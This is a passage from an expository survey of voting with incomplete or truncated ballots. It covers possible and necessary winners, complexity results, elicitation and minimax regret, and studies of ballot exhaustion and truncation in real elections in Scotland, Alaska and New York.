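| Copeland | most pairwise majority wins | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Ranked pairs | accept pairwise results from the largest majority down, skipping any that contradict earlier ones; the top option wins | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
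| Voting trees | a knockout tournament of majority votes | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Single transferable vote | drop the option with the fewest first places, and repeat | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Plurality with runoff | a majority vote between the two options with the most first places | NP-complete for a unique winner, easy for a co-winner | easy for a unique winner, coNP-complete for a co-winner |

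For the rules whose necessary winners are easy to compute, an algorithm can fix a rival (and, for maximin, one more option) and then complete each ballot in the rival's favour more or less independently. That doesn't work for Copeland, where a ballot matters only if it changes the result of a majority contest between two options, which depends on all the other ballots.

The odd result in the last row arises because an option is a necessary unique winner exactly when none of its rivals is a possible co-winner. So if possible co-winners are easy to find, necessary unique winners are too. There is no such link between possible unique winners and necessary co-winners.

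*Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (Shachnai, Shavitt and Wiese, 2025) summarizes how hard it is to find possible winners under different scoring rules. Nadja Betzler and Britta Dorn showed that the problem is easy under plurality and veto and NP-complete under every other pure scoring rule except one they could not settle, which gives 2 points for first place, 0 for last and 1 for everything in between. Dorothea Baumeister and Jörg Rothe proved that the problem is NP-complete under this rule too. A scoring rule is pure if adding an option to the election inserts one new score into the list and leaves the others unchanged. Plurality, veto, Borda and k-approval are all pure.

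Both problems are easier when there are only a few options. Most rules depend only on how many voters submit each ranking, and for any fixed number of options, the number of such tallies grows polynomially with the number of voters. Both problems are therefore easy under any such rule that can itself be computed quickly. With three options, for example, there are six complete rankings, and a hundred voters can be spread over them in about 97 million ways, compared with roughly 10^78 ways of assigning a ranking to each voter separately. So the hardness results matter less for an election with five candidates than for a group ranking hundreds of films or budget proposals.

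This relies on every vote counting equally. If some votes weigh more than others, as at a shareholders' meeting, finding possible winners is NP-complete for Borda, veto, Copeland, maximin and several other rules, even with a fixed number of options. The difficulty arises because even deciding whether blocks of votes of different sizes can be split evenly between two rivals is NP-complete.

### How long the computation takes

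Chakraborty, Delemazure and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners*, tested how much computational hardness matters in practice. Their program for finding necessary winners is a faster version of Xia and Conitzer's. With 100 options and 10,000 voters, it took at most 10 seconds under plurality, 2-approval and Borda. With 200 options, it took under 40 seconds, except for one Borda election that took 60 seconds.

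For possible winners under the hard rules, they used three phases:

- The program first computes the best total that each option could reach. The option with the highest best total must be a possible winner, because no rival can ever exceed that total. The program also drops any option that loses to some rival even if every ballot is completed in its favour against that rival.
- For each option still in doubt, it tries to build a completion in which the option wins. It puts the option high on each ballot and its strongest rivals low. If this works, the option is a possible winner, but if it fails, nothing follows.
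- Whatever is left goes to a general-purpose optimiser. The problem becomes a large set of yes-or-no variables, each of which records whether a given option takes a given place on a given ballot. With 25 options and 10,000 voters, there are 6.25 million of these.

The first two phases were usually enough. Of 75 artificial elections with 25 options and between 10 and 10,000 voters, only 9 reached the optimiser under Borda. Six of those hit the 2,000-second limit, and the other three took 6, 15 and 381 seconds. The elections that never reached the optimiser all finished in under 53 seconds. Under 2-approval, 13 elections reached the optimiser, and all of them finished in under 148 seconds. In a separate test on 10,000 artificial elections with 10 options and 100 voters, the first two phases were enough for about 92 percent under Borda.

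Chakraborty and colleagues also used two sets of real preferences, one from 228 people comparing eight desserts and the other from 5,456 people rating up to 24 kinds of travel attraction. The program found all the possible winners in under 23 seconds without using the optimiser. Both sets have few options, though, and the artificial elections show that a few cases can still be too hard for the program to solve.

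The difficulty of finding possible winners depends on which comparisons voters leave out. If each voter sorts the options into ranked tiers and leaves those within a tier uncompared, possible winners can be found in polynomial time under 2-approval. Under Borda the problem remains NP-complete, even if voters rank their top few and bottom few options and leave only the middle unranked. If voters instead rank only the options they know, such as films they have seen, and say nothing about the rest, the problem is hard under both rules.

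Chakraborty and colleagues found several possible winners in the dessert and travel data under every rule they tried. Lang notes that if voters each rank only the options they know, almost every option is typically a possible winner. To choose among the possible winners, a group can count the completions in which each one wins, or pick the one with the smallest worst-case regret.

### The range of ranks

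Ranks below first matter when a hiring committee interviews its top three candidates or a search engine shows ten results on its first page. Imber and Kimelfeld (2020), in *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences*, studied the best and worst rank an option can reach over all completions. In the four-voter example under Borda, a and b can each finish first or second, and c always finishes third. If the group were choosing two options instead of one, a and b would be certain to win, even though their order is unknown.

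An option is a possible winner exactly when its best rank is first, and a necessary winner exactly when its worst rank is first, with ties broken in its favour. Ranks are nevertheless harder to compute than winners. Imber and Kimelfeld proved that finding the best rank and finding the worst rank are both NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, under every positional scoring rule, including plurality and veto.

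The proof for the best rank uses another well-known puzzle, which is to find a small set of points in a network that together touch every line. Each line becomes a group of voters who must choose which of its two endpoints to put higher, and an endpoint that gets even one such vote finishes above a particular option. That option gets its best rank when the voters concentrate their votes on as few endpoints as possible, so finding that rank means solving the puzzle.

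Under some rules, these questions become easier when the rank is fixed in advance. For example, it is easy to decide whether an option can fall below third place under scoring rules whose points don't grow too fast with the number of options, and whether it can finish above third place under plurality and veto. The time needed still rises steeply as the fixed rank gets larger. But under maximin, it is easy to check whether an option is certain to come first and already hard to check whether it is certain to finish in the top two.

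### Voters on a line

Partial knowledge of a voter can also be described with the spatial model instead of a partial ranking. In this model, each voter and candidate has a position on a line, such as left to right in politics, and voters prefer closer candidates. With several issues, positions are points in a space with one dimension per issue. Imber, Israel and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information*, assumed that the candidates' positions are known but that each voter's position is known only to lie within an interval on each issue.

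Suppose three candidates stand at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and a voter who prefers closer candidates is somewhere between 1 and 3. Depending on her position, her ranking is 1, 2, 3; 2, 1, 3; 2, 3, 1; or 3, 2, 1. No partial ranking has exactly these four completions. Every pair of candidates appears in both orders among them, so the only partial ranking consistent with all four is a blank ballot. But a blank ballot also allows the two rankings that put candidate 2 last, which no voter on this line could have.

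When voters rank candidates by distance, the candidates' positions rule out many rankings. Ten candidates on a line allow at most 46 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings, because a voter's ranking changes only when her position crosses the midpoint between two candidates, and there are 45 pairs. A computer can therefore check every ranking a voter might hold. Imber and colleagues used this to show that necessary winners can be found in polynomial time under every positional scoring rule, for any fixed number of issues. Possible winners under k-approval can also be found in polynomial time on a line, but with two or more issues the problem is NP-complete when k is at least 3.

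Shachnai and colleagues extended the one-issue result to every rule that gives points to a fixed number of top places, such as the Eurovision Song Contest's 12 points for first place, 10 for second, and so on down to 1 for tenth. They turned the election into a scheduling problem in which voters are jobs, candidates are time slots, and the points a voter gives a candidate are the number of machines the job uses in that slot. A candidate can win if all the jobs can be scheduled without using too many machines in any slot. They also gave an algorithm for any scoring rule and any number of issues, with a running time that grows quickly only with the number of candidates. Weighted votes again make the problem harder, and under Borda it is NP-complete with four or more candidates, even with one issue.

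### Committees

Many elections choose several winners, and voters often just mark the candidates they approve of. An incomplete ballot leaves some candidates neither approved nor rejected. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) extends possible and necessary winners to this setting. A possible committee wins under at least one way of filling in the missing approvals, and a necessary committee wins under all of them. Once there is a necessary committee, voters don't need to provide any more information. The paper shows that computing either kind of committee is intractable in general for a broad class of rules, including some designed to represent minorities.

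When there are too many candidates for anyone to judge them all, another approach is to ask each voter a few well-chosen questions. Cities have held votes on more than 150 budget proposals, and a debate on climate law in Austria produced over 1,000 comments for people to vote on. *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (Springham, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) studies voters who approve of every candidate within some interval on a line. Its method finds a committee that represents large groups fairly. The average number of questions per voter doesn't depend on the number of candidates, and grows only with the logarithm of the product of the committee's size and the number of separate blocs in the electorate.

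*Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information* (Springham, Elkind and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several issues and to a stronger standard of fairness called EJR+. Suppose 1,000 voters elect a committee of 10, so that each seat corresponds to 100 voters. If 200 voters all approve of the same unelected candidate, EJR+ requires that at least one of them approves of two or more committee members. This minimum of two rises in proportion to the size of the group.

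The 2026 method guesses a committee and then asks each voter a small set of questions, such as whether she would reject every project more focused on the economy than a given one. Her answers show exactly which committee members she approves of, but not always whether she approves of other candidates. The method considers the worst case for the committee by assuming that she approves of every unelected candidate she might approve of. If no group is large enough to complain even then, the committee is fair however the voters would have answered the remaining questions. Otherwise, the method asks every voter for her full preferences and computes a fair committee from those.

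Like the test for a necessary winner, the check considers only the worst case. A committee that passes is guaranteed to be fair, but it may not be the one that a particular voting rule would have chosen from complete ballots. The fairness guarantee is often easier to obtain than the rule's choice. It holds in every case, though keeping the number of questions small depends on a good first guess and a large enough electorate.

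### The ranking behind the ballot

All of these methods treat a gap in a voter's ranking as something to fill in. Konczak and Lang distinguished epistemic incompleteness, where a voter has a complete ranking that is only partly known, from intrinsic incompleteness, where the voter refuses to compare some options. They listed three ways to apply a voting rule to incomplete ballots: apply it to every completion, apply it to selected completions, or rewrite it to accept partial rankings directly. They chose the first, which they thought was better suited to the epistemic case.

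If voter 4 has a full ranking that she hasn't reported, the counters can ask her which row of the Borda table matches it. But if she has no ranking of a and b, no row is correct, and the counters may never receive a complete ballot.

The method can still rule out c in that case, because c would lose whatever answer voter 4 was made to give. But the argument for electing a or b then has to come from the third approach, a rule that counts only "b above c".

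## Choosing a winner before every ranking is known

Suppose voter 4 has a full ranking of a, b and c but hasn't reported all of it. Complete ballots would then elect either a or b under the Borda count, but the people counting don't know which. They can ask her, estimate how likely each option is to win, or choose the option that would do the least harm if they turned out to be mistaken. With any of these methods, they could end up presenting a guess as the voters' decision.

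### Asking another question

Preference elicitation is the computer science term for collecting ballots piece by piece, using earlier answers to choose each question. In the four-voter example, one question is enough if the counters ask voter 4 whether she prefers a or b, because whichever she names wins. If they instead ask her to compare a with c and she prefers a, either a or b could still win, and they have to ask again.

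The counters can stop as soon as there is a necessary winner, an option that wins however the missing comparisons turn out. Deciding whether to stop is therefore the same problem as finding a necessary winner, as Xia and Conitzer note, so it is easy under the Borda count and hard under Copeland. *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (2009) distinguishes between asking one voter at a time for a whole ballot and asking for single comparisons, and either method can end early. If the four voters use plurality and ties go to a, the counters can stop after hearing from voters 1 and 2, who both rank a first, because the other two votes can at most tie a rival with a.

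Choosing good questions is harder than knowing when to stop asking. In *Vote Elicitation* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm observe that if the counters knew in advance who supported the eventual winner, they could question just enough of those voters. But they proved that for most voting rules, planning an efficient series of questions is NP-complete, even if the counters have guessed every ballot correctly beforehand.

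### How many questions the common rules need

Communication complexity is the number of bits (yes-or-no answers) that voters must send in the worst case under the best possible plan of questions. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) summarizes the known results and determines the communication complexity of instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote. Naming one of m options takes about log₂ m bits.

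| Rule | Bits per voter grow in proportion to | With 1,024 options |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, plurality with runoff | log m | 10 |
| Instant-runoff voting | (log m)² | 100 |
| Bucklin, voting trees | m | 1,024 |
| Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | m log m | 10,240 |

The last column ignores constant factors, so it is only a rough comparison between rules. For the rules in the bottom row, voters may have to report their complete rankings.

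Instant-runoff voting needs relatively few bits because the counters can ask every voter for a favourite, drop the option with the fewest supporters, ask only those supporters for their next choice, and repeat. When r options are left, the one dropped has at most 1/r of the voters. If there are m options at the start, the average voter therefore answers at most about 1 + 1/m + 1/(m − 1) + … + 1/2 questions over the whole count. This total grows like log m, and each answer takes up to log m bits.

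To show that no plan does much better, de Panafieu and colleagues constructed a large family of elections that all have the same winner. For any two of them, some mix of their ballots produces a different winner. If voters sent the same messages in both elections, they would also send those messages in the mixture, and the counters would announce the wrong winner for it. The voters must therefore send enough bits to tell all the elections in the family apart.

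A group choosing among 16 options can find the Condorcet winner with 26 majority votes instead of voting on all 120 pairs. It holds a knockout tournament, which takes 15 votes, and then compares the champion with the 11 options it has not yet met. If the champion loses or ties any of these votes, there is no Condorcet winner. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) credits this method to Ariel Procaccia. It also proves limits on how much the number of questions can be reduced for scoring rules, which hold even if the counters choose their questions at random.

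Voters also need to provide less information if their preferences are single-peaked, meaning the options lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. According to *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017), the number of comparisons needed to learn a voter's whole ranking of m options then grows in proportion to m instead of m log m. De Panafieu and colleagues found that, under the same condition, instant-runoff voting needs only about as much communication as plurality.

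Worst-case figures are not very informative about an election in which one option is far ahead. In *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, Shah and Yu (2026) instead compare the number of questions a plan uses with the fewest that someone who already knew every ballot would need to prove who won. They allow only the question "What is your next favourite?" Under plurality, asking every voter once takes at most about twice the minimum, because no option is certain to win until at least half of the voters have answered. No other plan can guarantee a better ratio.

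Under the Borda count, the number of questions needed to find the winner can depend heavily on which voters the counters ask. Suppose there are 101 voters and 50 options. Fifty voters rank x first and y second, fifty rank y first and x second, and the last voter ranks x second to last and y last. Once every voter has named their top two options, x and y are tied and no other option can catch them. Finding the winner takes 4,949 questions in total if the counters keep asking everyone, but only 249 if they stop asking voters who have already placed both x and y.

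Shah and Yu tested this pruning method on more than 7,000 real elections and found that it typically used about twice the minimum number of questions, with no clear increase as the number of options grew. They also give a questioning method for the Borda count that never uses more than 20√m times the minimum, where m is the number of options and is at least five. No such guarantee is possible for rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, because the worst-case ratio for those rules grows in proportion to m.

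Counters who keep asking voters for rankings until the result is certain don't have to guess, but the voters might. If voter 4 has no ranking of a and b but feels that she must give one, she may toss a coin, and the counters will record a win of 6–5 or better for whichever option comes up. They can avoid this by letting her answer that she can't compare the two. They may then run out of questions before finding a necessary winner, but they will know that the missing ranking reflects a real gap in her preferences.

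### Probabilities for the completions

Sometimes the counters can't ask voters for more of their rankings. For such cases, Bachrach, Betzler and Faliszewski (2010), in *Probabilistic Possible Winner Determination*, suggest counting the completions in which each option wins and treating all completions as equally likely. In the four-voter example, b wins in two of the three completions and a in one, so b's probability of winning is 2/3 and a's is 1/3. If every completion has a nonzero probability, an option is a possible winner when its probability of winning is above 0 and a necessary winner when that probability is 1.

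These probabilities are hard to compute in general. Bachrach and colleagues proved that counting the completions in which an option wins is #P-hard under plurality, even if each voter leaves only one pair unranked. An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and the matching #P problem is to count the solutions. Showing that x is a possible winner under plurality is easy because a computer needs to find only one suitable way of matching ballots to options. To calculate x's probability, it needs to count all such ways, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

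For any fixed number of options, a computer can still calculate the probabilities in polynomial time under rules that treat all voters alike. Bachrach and colleagues also give a randomized method that approximates the count for any rule whose winner is easy to compute. An estimate from 1,000 randomly chosen completions is usually within about 3 percentage points of the true probability.

The harder problem is deciding how likely each completion is. Here are three reasonable ways to assign probabilities to voter 4's completions:

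| Assumption | a, b, c | b, a, c | b, c, a | Chance that a wins | Chance that b wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All completions are equally likely | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Voter 4 is equally likely to prefer a or b | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Voter 4 resembles the other three voters | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With the same ballots, b is the favourite under the first assumption, a and b are level under the second, and a is the favourite under the third. Bachrach and colleagues call equal weights "our best guess" when nothing else is known, and mention learning the distribution from the votes already seen as an alternative. Dorothea Baumeister and Tobias Hogrebe (2020) study equal weights alongside two other models. One assumes that voters' rankings cluster around a known ranking, and the other uses an explicit list of probabilities for each voter. Baumeister and Hogrebe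 found that the difficulty of the computation varies greatly with the model and the voting rule.

People who agree on the probabilities may still disagree about what to maximize. Ping and Stoyanovich (2023), in *Most Expected Winner*, propose choosing the option with the highest expected score instead of the one most likely to win. In the last row of the table, a is twice as likely to win as b, but both have an expected Borda score of 5⅓, because a leads by one point when it wins and trails by two when it loses. In their example of a plurality election with two voters, the two criteria choose different options. One voter has a 70 percent chance of ranking a first and otherwise ranks b first. The other is equally likely to rank b or c first. Option a has the best chance of winning or tying, at 70 percent against 65 for b, but b has the higher expected score, 0.8 points against 0.7.

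The objection about guessing is strongest here, because the result can depend on an assumption that no voter made. If the counters announce b based on equal weights, they are forecasting how voter 4 would have voted. One reply is that a group that has to decide today may reasonably use a forecast, as long as it publishes its assumptions with the result. Another is to use probabilities only to choose which questions to ask. In *Group Decision Making with Partial Preferences*, Lu (2015) learns models of voters' preferences from past data and uses them to plan rounds of questions. The committee method of Springham and colleagues uses its first guess in a similar way, so a bad guess takes up more of the voters' time but doesn't affect the fairness of the outcome.

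Probabilities are easier to defend if they come from a random draw instead of an assumption about voters. Suppose the counters collect complete ballots from a random sample of voters. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (2015) shows that, for a fixed number of options, the sample size needed under all the common rules is proportional to (1/ε²) log(1/δ), where ε is the margin of victory as a share of the voters and δ is the accepted chance of naming the wrong winner. The size of the electorate doesn't matter, but halving the margin quadruples the sample needed. The method requires a lower limit on the margin, which the counters may not know in advance, and the sampled voters must be able to rank every option.

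### Minimizing the worst loss

It is also possible to choose a winner without using probabilities at all. Lu and Boutilier, in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* (2011), apply an idea from decision theory called minimax regret. For a given completion of the ballots, an option's regret is the winner's score minus its own. Its maximum regret is the largest value this takes over all completions, and the group chooses the option whose maximum regret is smallest. In the four-voter example, measured in Borda points:

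| Completion of voter 4's ballot | Regret of a | Regret of b | Regret of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| b, c, a | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Maximum regret | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The group chooses b, which is at most one point behind the winner whatever voter 4's ranking is. Maximum regret is easy to compute under any positional scoring rule, because Xia and Conitzer's test for a necessary winner already computes how far each rival could get ahead. An option's maximum regret is 0 exactly when it is certain to win or tie for first. The counters can keep asking questions until the smallest maximum regret reaches 0, or stop earlier at a level the group will accept.

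Regret can also guide the choice of questions. Lu and Boutilier take the option with the smallest maximum regret and the rival that could beat it by that much, then choose the question whose answer could reduce the rival's lead the most. In the example, the option is b and the rival is a, so the counters ask voter 4 whether she prefers b to a, and her answer settles the election.

Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, tested this strategy with the Borda count on two sets of real rankings. The table gives the average number of comparisons each voter had to make before the winner was certain:

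| Data | Options | Regret-based questions | Random questions | Sorting every full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rankings of kinds of sushi | 10 | 11.82 | 20.63 | 25 |
| 3,662 ballots from Dublin North, 2002 | 12 | 18.57 | 31.22 | 33 |

A group that accepts an approximate winner can stop asking questions much sooner. On the Dublin ballots, the smallest maximum regret fell to 18 percent of its starting value after 5.82 comparisons per voter, while asking random questions took 24.03. But the starting value allows the chosen option to be as much as 11 points per voter behind the winner, so 18 percent of it still allows a gap of about 2 points. That is the worst case, and the actual gap may well be much smaller.

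The experiment used only the 3,662 of Dublin North's 43,942 ballots that ranked all 12 candidates. Every simulated voter could therefore answer every question, so the results provide little evidence about people who left candidates out. The strategy also saves less when voters' rankings have little in common. In artificial elections with 100 voters and 20 options, the counters needed nearly complete rankings when voters ranked the options almost at random.

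### A safe choice that cannot win

Minimax regret can choose an option that has no chance of winning. Lu and Boutilier's example uses 2-approval, which gives a point to each of a voter's top two options. The smallest version has five voters and five options, and minimax regret chooses z. One voter's top two are x and z, and another's are y and z. The other three voters all put z last, x above u, and y above v, and leave the remaining pairs open.

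Option z has exactly 2 points in every completion. Each of the last three voters must rank either x or y first, so at least one of these two gets 2 more points and finishes with 3 or more, which means z cannot win. But if the group chooses x, all three voters might have y and v as their top two, and x would then lose to y by 4 points to 1. Minimax regret selects z because z can finish at most 2 points behind the winner, while x or y could finish 3 points behind.

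If the right result is the candidate the complete ballots would have elected, z is certainly wrong, and a group that announces z as the voters' choice knows that claim is false. Lu and Boutilier don't see this as a problem, because z is a compromise with a guaranteed score, while x and y might each do very badly. They add that a group that insists on a possible winner can choose the one with the smallest maximum regret.

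This defence assumes that points measure how good an option is for the voters. Lu and Boutilier note that any voting rule can be written with a score of 1 for the winner and 0 for everything else. With those scores, a, b and c all have a maximum regret of 1 in the four-voter example, since each loses in at least one completion, so the method does not favour b even over c, which never wins. The argument for b should therefore not persuade people who care only about who wins.

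The best reply to the objection that this is guessing is to announce the guarantee along with the choice. "Option b is at most one Borda point behind the winner" is true however voter 4 completes her ballot. This guarantee assumes that she has a complete ranking, and Lu and Boutilier say they are not dealing with voters who can't compare some options.

### Who chooses the questions

If a group chooses an option that is not a necessary winner, the person asking the questions can influence the result. Suppose that voter 4's full ranking is b, a, c, so b would win with complete ballots. If the chair asks only "b or c?", voter 4's ballot is the same as in the four-voter example, and both equal weights and minimax regret choose b. If the chair asks only "a or c?", voter 4 truthfully says a. The completions are then a, b, c; a, c, b; and b, a, c. Option a wins in the first two and has a maximum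 regret of 1, compared with 2 for b, so both methods choose a.

*Manipulative Elicitation* (Dey 2017) proves that a chair who chooses which comparisons to collect can make minimax regret elect any option that does not have the worst possible score. This holds under plurality, the Borda count and many other rules. Suppose ten voters use plurality, and nine rank x first while one ranks w first. The chair collects only the comparisons between w and the options that each voter ranks below it. Option w certainly has one first place, so it can lose by at most 9 to 1, a regret of 8. Every other option might have no first places while w has all ten, a regret of 10. Minimax regret therefore elects w, although nine of the ten voters prefer x.

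As a safeguard, Dey proposes requiring at least a certain number of voters to compare each pair of options. Finding a set of questions that elects the chair's favourite is then NP-complete under all the common rules he considers. This protection is limited because a small election may still be easy to rig. But the attack assumes that the chair already knows everyone's complete ranking, which is rarely true. A chair who must keep asking until there is a necessary winner can't rig the result this way. If voter 4 answers truthfully, b wins whichever question comes first.

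## Shortened ballots in real elections

In public elections with ranked ballots, voters decide how many candidates to rank, and many leave some unranked. Scotland elects its local councillors by the single transferable vote, usually three or four to a ward. McCune and Naber (2026), in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections*, examined 5.48 million ballots from 1,070 of these elections. Only 13.2 percent ranked all the candidates or all but one, which is equivalent because the omitted candidate is implicitly last. Another 58 percent ranked fewer candidates than there were seats to fill.

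A truncated ballot ranks a voter's top few options and stops. It is a partial ranking that places every listed option above every unlisted one, so only pairs of unlisted options are unranked. Voter 4's ballot in the four-voter example isn't truncated, because "b above c" leaves open whether a belongs at the top, in the middle or at the bottom.

### Candidates the voter left off

Pairwise counts usually treat unlisted candidates as tied for last place. The Borda count also has to give them points, which can be done in several ways. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (Zhou, Wang and Guo, 2024) defines the first three in this table. The fourth is the "highest empty place" version from *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*. The ballot lists a, b and c, in that order, out of five candidates.

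| Convention | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted candidates get no points | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlisted candidates get no points, and the last listed candidate gets 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlisted candidates share the remaining points equally | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unlisted candidates all get the points for the highest empty place | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The second convention gives short ballots less weight. If two voters list only a, and a third ranks b, c, d, e, a, a beats b 8 points to 4 under the first convention but loses 3 to 5 under the second. The third convention gives each unlisted candidate its average score over all completions of the ballot, so every ballot awards the same total number of points.

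### How a ballot runs out

An instant-runoff count needs no points for unlisted candidates. When a candidate is eliminated, each of their ballots goes to the voter's next remaining choice, and a ballot is exhausted once all the candidates it lists are eliminated. McCune and Naber illustrate this with Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, which had 188,571 ballots. Mary Peltola had 75,787 first choices, Sarah Palin 58,974 and Nick Begich 53,810, so Begich was eliminated. Of his ballots, 27,070 went to Palin, 15,478 went to Peltola, and 11,262 listed nobody else. Peltola won by 91,265 to 86,044, with 48.4 percent of all ballots.

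The rule accepts short ballots, so the election had a definite winner. But the ballots don't determine who would have won if everyone had ranked all three candidates. Palin would have won if at least 8,242 of the 11,262 exhausted ballots, or 73 percent, had listed her second. Palin and Peltola are therefore both possible winners. Begich is not, because he would still drop out first. Completing the ballots can't change anyone's first choice.

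When there are several seats, many exhausted ballots have already helped to elect someone. Under the single transferable vote, a candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota, and any votes above the quota pass to those voters' next choices. If the Alaskan ballots had filled two seats, the quota would have been 62,858, and Peltola would have exceeded it by 12,929 votes. Each of her ballots would have passed on about 0.17 of a vote. The 23,733 ballots that listed only Peltola, 12.6 percent of all ballots, would have been exhausted, but only 2.2 percent of the total voting weight would have been lost.

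Across the Scottish elections, 27.9 percent of ballots were exhausted by the end of the count, but only 7.1 percent of the voting weight was lost. In total, 5.4 percent of ballots were exhausted without the voter's first choice winning a seat. McCune and Naber found a similar pattern in 477 local elections in New South Wales, where voters must rank a minimum number of candidates. There, 20.9 percent of ballots were exhausted and 6.6 percent of the weight was lost.

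FairVote's *What if Voters Don't Rank all the Candidates?* argues that exhausted ballots are not a problem because votes for minor candidates in a single-choice election also have no effect on the contest between the top two. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers single-choice voting, but it doesn't show whether fuller ballots would have elected someone else.

### Cutting ballots to the top few names

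Some places limit how many candidates a voter may rank. Minneapolis allows three and New York City five. Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, give an example with 500 voters in which the limit decides the winner:

| Stage of the count | A | B | C | D | Exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 134 | 139 | 107 | 120 | 0 |
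| C drops out | 172 | 155 | – | 173 | 0 |
| B drops out, no limit | 309 | – | – | 191 | 0 |
| B drops out, two names allowed | 172 | – | – | 173 | 155 |

When B is eliminated, 137 of B's 155 ballots transfer to A and 18 to D. These transfers all go to the voter's third choice, so if voters could rank only two candidates, none of the ballots would transfer and D would win by one vote. If voters could rank only one, B would win. A is the Condorcet winner on the original ballots if unlisted candidates are treated as tied for last.

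If the right winner is the one the full ballots would elect, D is the wrong winner. Someone who saw only the two-name ballots couldn't know this, because some ways of completing them elect A and others elect D.

To find out how often this happens, Dickerson and colleagues took real ballots, cut each one to its top k names, and recounted them by instant runoff. They used 1,171 elections in which voters could rank every candidate and nobody had a majority of first choices: 1,066 Scottish council elections, 82 American political elections, and 23 American Psychological Association elections. Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats, but the study counted them as if they filled only one.

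| Names kept | Elections tested | Same winner as with uncut ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,171 | 76.1% |
| 2 | 1,139 | 89.7% |
| 3 | 1,073 | 96.8% |
| 4 | 926 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 708 | 99.7% |
| 6 | 418 | 100% |

Of the 132 elections that were actually single-winner, only three had a different winner when the ballots were cut to two or more names. One was a 2021 Republican primary for the New York City Council, which Mario Kepi won with ballots cut to one or two names and David Carr won with three or four. Allowing more names usually brings the result closer to that of the uncut ballots, but not always. In one Scottish ward with 11 candidates, the same candidate won at every limit except nine names.

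Kilgour, Grégoire and Foley (2020) had found much larger effects, mostly in simulated elections. Dickerson and colleagues report that cutting ballots to two names in the random model changed the winner in about 20 percent of elections with four candidates and 40 percent with six. In more than half of the simulated six-candidate elections under a spatial model, different ballot limits produced different winners. The same was true of 65 of the 218 six-candidate elections in the real data.

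Part of the gap probably arises because most ballots were already short. Most of the Scottish ballots that McCune and Naber studied, which come from nearly the same elections, ranked three candidates or fewer, so a limit of three would leave them unchanged. The study is therefore good evidence that a limit of three or more would rarely have changed the winner, given the ballots people cast. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone ranked all the candidates. It also assumes that voters don't respond to the limit, for example by using their last available ranking for a strong candidate they like less.

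### Completing exhausted ballots

In *Simpler Than You Think*, Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2026) estimated who would have won 110 American contests if voters had kept ranking candidates. The contests came from New York City's 2021 Democratic primaries, Alaska's 2024 elections and Portland's 2024 city council elections. They judged that completing the exhausted ballots would probably have changed the winner in three of the contests.

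In New York's 2021 mayoral primary, Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 404,513 votes to 397,316. Another 140,202 ballots were exhausted by the final count, and Garcia would have needed just under 53 percent of them to win. When Deshpande and colleagues completed these ballots using the rankings of all other voters, Adams almost always won. When they used only voters with the same first choice, Garcia probably won. The second method seems more realistic because it uses more of what each voter reported, but it assumes that people who stopped ranking had the same preferences as people who carried on. We therefore can't determine from the 2021 ballots whether Adams would have won if every ballot had been complete.

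McCune and Naber first tried the most extreme case for Scotland, adding the strongest losing candidate to the first empty place on every ballot that didn't already list that candidate. This gave the loser a seat in 745 of the 1,070 elections, or 69.6 percent, so in those elections the loser was a possible winner. They then tried a more plausible method, filling in short ballots based on how other voters continued. If 10 voters continued from A to B, 20 to C and 25 to D, McCune and Naber split the ballots that listed only A in the same proportions, and they repeated this for longer ballots. This changed one seat in each of 130 elections, or 3.5 percent of all seats.

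In most of these elections, the ballots alone don't determine who wins every seat, but in most cases the official winners would probably have kept their seats if the ballots had been complete. The 3.5 percent figure depends on the method used to complete the ballots, which no one can check against voters' unreported preferences.

### Asking only for the top k

Organizers can also shorten ballots on purpose to save voters effort. Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020), in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, study elections in which every voter lists exactly k candidates. They assume that the organizers want the winner that complete ballots would have produced under the same rule, so there is a clear standard for calling a result wrong. They use two measures of quality:

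- how often the short ballots elect the same candidate as the complete ones
- the score ratio, which is the true winner's score divided by the score of the candidate who was elected, both calculated from complete ballots

The second measure shows how far the elected candidate's score fell short of the true winner's. A ratio of 1 means that the two scores are equal.

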